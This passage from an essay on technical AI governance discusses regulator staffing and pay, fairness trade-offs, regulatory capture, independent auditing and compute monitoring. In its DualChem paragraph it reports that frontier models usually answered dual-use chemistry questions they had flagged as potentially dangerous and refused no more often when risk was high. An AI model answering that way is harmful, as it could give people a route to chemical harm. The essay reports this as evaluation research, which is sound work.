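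CAISSI therefore fits the paper's claim about capacity better than either of the others, but a lack of expertise is only part of its problem. The American institute could recruit well when it had political backing, and in 2024 it hired Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, as its head of AI safety. It also lacks a permanent director and permission to publish, which more applicants alone would not fix.

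### Pay and hiring

Recent advertisements for jobs at the AI Office offered between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer, and EU staff pay little tax. That compares well with most academic jobs, but technical employees of leading AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars a year. No public body will match that. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave it little room even to narrow the gap, whereas the British institute can pay more than ordinary civil service rates.

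Pay is only part of the explanation, because the British institute can't match company salaries either. The Commission takes months to hire, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. It employs only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance nationalities, which shrinks a small pool of specialists further. The British institute can hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and its founders freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy. At least two people left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. A government could copy most of the institute's arrangements without paying close to Silicon Valley salaries, although the Commission would have to change rules that apply to all its staff.

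The EU's hiring process can be slow. Applications for the post of lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the job was still vacant the following autumn. By August 2026 Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, had taken it, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Office did better with less senior posts, recruiting 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024.

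Governments can also borrow experts. Reuel and colleagues suggested that researchers could serve on the AI Act's scientific panel without leaving their universities, and this has since become possible. In June 2026 the Commission appointed 60 independent experts for two-year terms (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel advises the AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose models. It gives them access to specialists they could not hire full-time, for instance in a narrow branch of biosecurity, but the Office still needs staff who know which questions to ask and can do the daily work of a case.

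As US examples, the paper points to fellowships such as TechCongress and Horizon, which place people with technical skills in policy jobs, and to sabbaticals for academics. These let researchers find out whether they like government work without a long commitment. But people also leave regularly, so an agency that relies on these programs has to keep explaining its work to newcomers.

The largest American effort was the National AI Talent Surge, a federal recruitment drive that began under Executive Order 14110. Reuel and colleagues cite it as a sign of governments' new interest in technical staff. The Biden White House counted more than 200 hires by July 2024. Early in 2025, a few weeks after President Trump revoked the order, his administration began mass dismissals of federal employees on probation, which put recent recruits at particular risk. In December 2025, the administration announced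 the US Tech Force, a programme to recruit about 1,000 technologists to work in government for two years. They will mainly modernise the government's own technology rather than oversee AI companies.

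## Would more technical research and staff make AI governance effective?

Even if Reuel and colleagues are right that AI governance lacks both technical research and technical staff, more of each might not make it effective, because people may disagree about what a rule is for, and the experts may have a stake in the outcome. Their ICML talk included a slide on such objections to their position.

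### Disagreements about values

The position paper lists the lack of an agreed definition of fairness as a research gap. But part of the problem is that reasonable definitions conflict.

Suppose a court uses software to predict which defendants would commit another crime if released on bail. The software flags 80 percent of future offenders in each of two groups, and 80 percent of the people it flags in each group would reoffend. By those two measures, it treats the groups alike.

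| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of harmless defendants flagged | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |

A harmless defendant in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in group B. Better engineering would not remove the conflict. If p is the share of a group that would reoffend, t the share of future offenders the software catches, and v the share of flagged people who would reoffend, then

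share of harmless people flagged = t × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p).

If t and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the result must differ too, unless the software never flags anyone wrongly. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that certain definitions of fairness cannot all hold at once.

A regulator can still set a numerical threshold. Under guidance from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a hiring rate for a protected group below 80 percent of the majority's rate is initial evidence of discrimination. Companies have built this "80 percent rule" into software, often by discarding information that correlates with traits such as race or sex. Guha and colleagues point out that the discarded information may be the best predictor of who would do the job well. Enforcing the rule strictly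 through software may also resemble using a quota, which American antidiscrimination law disfavours.

Technical research such as Kleinberg's proof still helps here by showing lawmakers that they have a choice to make. Researchers can also estimate the drawbacks of each option and whom it would hurt, but they have no special authority to choose. Guha and colleagues warn that a legislature that enacts only general principles leaves the choice to companies and agencies. The EU did something similar when it wrote "appropriate levels" of accuracy into the AI Act and had standards committees work out the details.

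Reuel and colleagues mostly accept this. They reject techno-solutionism, which treats social or political problems as if a technical fix alone could solve them, and they call technical work "only one component" of AI governance. In their later research agenda, they go further and say that solving every problem in it would not solve AI governance. One of their examples is which countries get a say in international decisions about AI, a question no algorithm will settle. They are less careful in the position paper, where they put fairness on the same list as missing privacy tools. A researcher who took the list at face value might invent another fairness metric, when the problem is that the law doesn't specify which existing one to use.

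### Which experts?

A few weeks before the position paper appeared, the research institute Data & Society asked governments to hire social scientists and humanities scholars. Oduro and Kneese (2024) argue in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise* that technical assessments alone are not enough, because a system's effects depend on the people and institutions around it. They want these scholars involved in hiring plans, government purchasing and the writing of standards.

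One of their examples comes from Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Roel Dobbe, who examined official reports on two crashes of autonomous vehicles on public roads. Investigators found that both vehicles had appropriate technical safety measures, but the human operators rarely used them or used them hesitantly. An engineer who tested only the vehicle could have missed the cause. In another, researchers at the University of Washington recorded their own use of generative AI over several months and noticed subtle prejudice against disabled people in some of its output, which a standard benchmark would detect only if its designers had thought to test for it.

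Oduro and Kneese say they do not mean to devalue technical interventions, and Reuel and colleagues say effective governance needs the social sciences and public engagement, which they leave outside the scope of their paper. Their disagreement matters in practice when an agency has a fixed number of posts. Both groups looked to the National AI Talent Surge, a recruitment drive, but Oduro and Kneese wanted some of its jobs to require no technical background.

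The right mix of technical staff and social scientists probably depends on the agency's job. The AI Office's small safety team already has to cover several technical specialisms, so it could spare few posts for anthropologists. A national authority that oversees hiring software has more use for people who know how employers discriminate. American social scientists, working with community groups, uncovered housing discrimination through large audits long before landlords used algorithms.

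Hiring for "sociotechnical" expertise is also harder than it sounds. The word comes from British sociologists whom mine owners hired to find out why coal miners were rejecting new machinery that made their work easier. The miners valued working in small teams and had organised their communities around it. In *The Sociotechnical Turn in AI Governance*, Mehrotra, De Winkel and colleagues (2025) report that the term has since taken on different meanings, and that some authors apply it to technical work that would have looked the same without it. Their findings are preliminary, but an agency could easily make the same mistake by adding a social scientist to a project after the engineers have settled the design.

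Experts of either kind also need to do more than write up their findings in plain language. In *Troubling translation*, Oduro, Marwick and colleagues (2025) argue from two case studies that research enters AI policy through meaningful relationships, and that "translation" alone is not enough. Two cases are limited evidence for a general rule, but the argument supports the position paper's call for closer collaboration. It also makes some of the paper's low-commitment suggestions, such as answering public requests for comment, look weak.

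### Capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator's decisions shift towards the interests of the industry it regulates. In their slide, Reuel and colleagues say technical AI governance could encourage capture because experts move between companies and government, and because complicated rules are harder for outsiders to scrutinise and easier for lobbyists to shape. They also warn of cultural capture, in which a regulator "begins to think like the regulated industry". *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023), a paper on regulating language models, also includes intellectual and ideological dominance in its account of capture.

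Cultural capture can happen without corruption, because an honest official who learned the field at an AI company may take that company's tests as the natural definition of safety. Reuel and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chart of the organisations behind the 100 most cited AI papers, since industry shapes much of the research that regulators rely on. This risk makes the UK AI Security Institute's success in hiring from leading companies a little less reassuring, although there is no evidence that those recruits have treated their former employers leniently.

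However, an agency without its own experts is at least as vulnerable to capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, observes that policymakers who know they lack expertise turn to those who have it, which in AI often means the dominant companies. The Federal Aviation Administration's dependence on Boeing is a similar case. In-house staff at least give a government someone who can tell when a company's explanation is self-serving. The risk of capture is therefore a better reason to care about who pays the experts and sets their questions than to hire fewer of them.

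The danger is plainest in standards bodies, which, as Reuel and colleagues note, rely mainly on contributions from the industry concerned. That does little harm when everyone wants the same thing, such as electronic devices that work together. But a standard under the AI Act can determine how much a developer must spend to comply, which gives the developer a reason to argue for a weak one. The paper proposes that more academic researchers and civil society groups take part. They would help, but a company can pay its staff to attend years of meetings, while an academic usually has to give up research time.

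The American testing centre, CAISSI, offers a recent example of a government borrowing expertise from a company. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve either good or harmful purposes. DualChem came out of an agreement, announced in February 2025, between the centre and Scale AI, a company that builds tests and testing infrastructure for AI. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered roughly half correctly, and the best reached about 67 percent. The models usually answered even the questions they had identified as potentially dangerous, and they were no more likely to refuse when the risk was high and the benefit low.

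Those findings are unflattering to the industry. The government chose chemistry as the subject, and Scale's head of policy said the government must interpret the results and make the policy decisions. This division of labour is sensible, and on the evidence so far DualChem isn't an example of capture. Caution is still warranted, because Scale hopes to build such tests for any subject the government cares about, and the centre, with its small budget, may come to depend on tests it could not have built and cannot easily check. Scale also isn't a neutral supplier, because Meta, which develops AI models, bought a 49 percent non-voting stake in the company in 2025.

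Governments could reduce such conflicts by changing who selects and pays the testers. In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh propose a federal body that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers into a common fund, and assign an auditor to each audit. At present, a developer usually decides which outside organisation gets access and on what terms, as with Anthropic's right to veto METR's review. Garcia and Siegel Singh go too far, however, in saying that AI safety claims now rest entirely on tests that companies run themselves or commission from vendors they choose, since the British and American institutes also test models.

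Good evidence for the central idea comes from another industry. In the Indian state of Gujarat, Esther Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the auditors who measure pollution from factories. Auditors whom the factories chose and paid routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and checked some of their readings, the auditors reported more truthfully and the factories polluted less. AI auditors have a harder task because they have no equivalent of a smokestack reading to check against.

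The clearinghouse's fees would be opt-in, so a developer that expected an embarrassing audit could stay out unless a law, an insurer or a large customer gave it a reason to join. The clearinghouse would also be part of the federal government, and Garcia and Siegel Singh themselves argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence. It would need its own technical staff to decide which auditors to accredit, so although the proposal would make better use of experts, it would work best alongside the hiring that Reuel and colleagues want.

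### Tools that nobody has to use

New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an annual bias audit and publish a summary. The main calculation simply divides each group's selection rate by that of the most selected group. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found published audits from only 18. Some of the others may not have used such tools. Outsiders cannot tell, and could not with a better fairness metric, because the law gives employers considerable discretion to decide whether it applies to them.

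Even a determined public body can fail if it lacks authority. Ben Gansky of Arizona State University studied three years of emails between a group of public planners in Oregon and their AI supplier. The planners knew what they wanted to find out, and they insisted that the company and its technology be transparent and accountable. But they had no legal right to the information, and they ran into trade secrecy and non-disclosure agreements.

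National governments can create such rights and sometimes choose not to. The US executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for developers to share models with federal evaluators. According to a 2026 Hoover Institution analysis, the order explicitly rules out its use as authority for mandatory licensing, and it replaced a more ambitious draft that the president withdrew because he did not want to hinder American AI leadership. CAISSI's unpublished test reports are another case where the technical work has been done but no one has decided to use it publicly.

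But better tools can make a reluctant government or company more willing to act, as Mauricio Baker argued about inspections. If the Oregon planners could have checked the supplier's claims without seeing its data, trade secrecy would have been a weaker excuse, though the company might still have refused. Such research probably matters most when the parties are hesitant about oversight and least when they firmly oppose it.

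### Fitting rules to the staff available

If experts and tools are scarce, a government could also write rules that need fewer of them. Guha and colleagues examined four popular proposals for regulating AI in the United States and found technical and institutional obstacles to each.

| Proposal | Technical obstacle | Institutional obstacle | Possible side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure to the public | Some information may be impossible to collect | Officials must know what to ask for and check the answers | Heavier burdens on some companies than others |
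| Registration with the government | Criteria may not track risk | Large numbers of systems, evasion, and overlap between agencies | Less independent evaluation |
| Licensing before development or release | Standards that suit every use are hard to define | Supervision and enforcement need a capable agency | Protection for large incumbents |
| Auditing | Uniform criteria are hard to find | Auditors may depend on the companies they check | High cost |

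A developer could avoid registration, for instance, by training several models below a compute threshold and combining their outputs. Licensing requires the most from a government. In an earlier policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2023) note that several companies supported forms of licensing and might benefit from keeping competitors out.

They prefer measures that a government can run with limited staff. One is a system for reporting harmful incidents, like the US Food and Drug Administration's system for side effects of medicines. Another is government oversight of private auditors, like the board that supervises the auditors of American public companies. They would strengthen existing agencies instead of creating a single AI regulator, since at least eight agencies already have authority over some use of AI.

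Sometimes the least burdensome way to reduce a risk from AI is to regulate something else. To address the fear that a chatbot could help someone make a biological weapon, Guha and colleagues suggest tighter checks on the laboratories that could synthesise the pathogen. They support this partly by showing that Wikipedia gave pointers similar to those that students had got from chatbots in 2023. That comparison provides little evidence about today's models, but checks on laboratories would be useful wherever an attacker got the instructions.

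These proposals would make a staff shortage less damaging but would not end it. Incident reports are easy to collect, but someone has to work out which ones matter and what caused them. Reporting works best for frequent, small-scale harms, because regulators can learn from the early cases. It offers less protection against a first catastrophe, although reports of near misses would help. Guha and colleagues themselves call the government's shortage of AI talent daunting and want the government to hire and train more experts. The position paper cites their work to support its case.

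### When the tools work too well

Even if a technical tool makes governments more effective, it can also help them do harm. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge in their agenda that chip-based monitoring meant to detect the training of the largest models could also let a government spy on people who use the same hardware for legitimate purposes.

The position paper discusses China's 2021 rules on recommendation algorithms, which require providers to keep to "mainstream values", spread "positive energy" and stop "negative information". Reuel and colleagues treat this as another requirement that current technology cannot fully meet, because methods for aligning a model with chosen values are imperfect and users can get around them. Closing that gap would make censorship more reliable, a problem they do not seem to fully notice. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues,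 2026) argues that a state needs both the ability to govern digital systems and a legitimate basis for doing so. It calls ability without legitimacy "authoritarian efficiency" and the opposite "institutional impotence", so Engin, Gordon and colleagues would not accept leaving governments without tools as the answer.

Engineers can limit some of the danger of surveillance through design. One chip performing 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need almost 800 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. A government looking for large training runs can therefore monitor only big data centres and collect only totals of computing use, without seeing what individual users are doing. Whether it stops there depends on its laws and courts, because hardware that can monitor a company's training run could also monitor a dissident's work in the same data centre.
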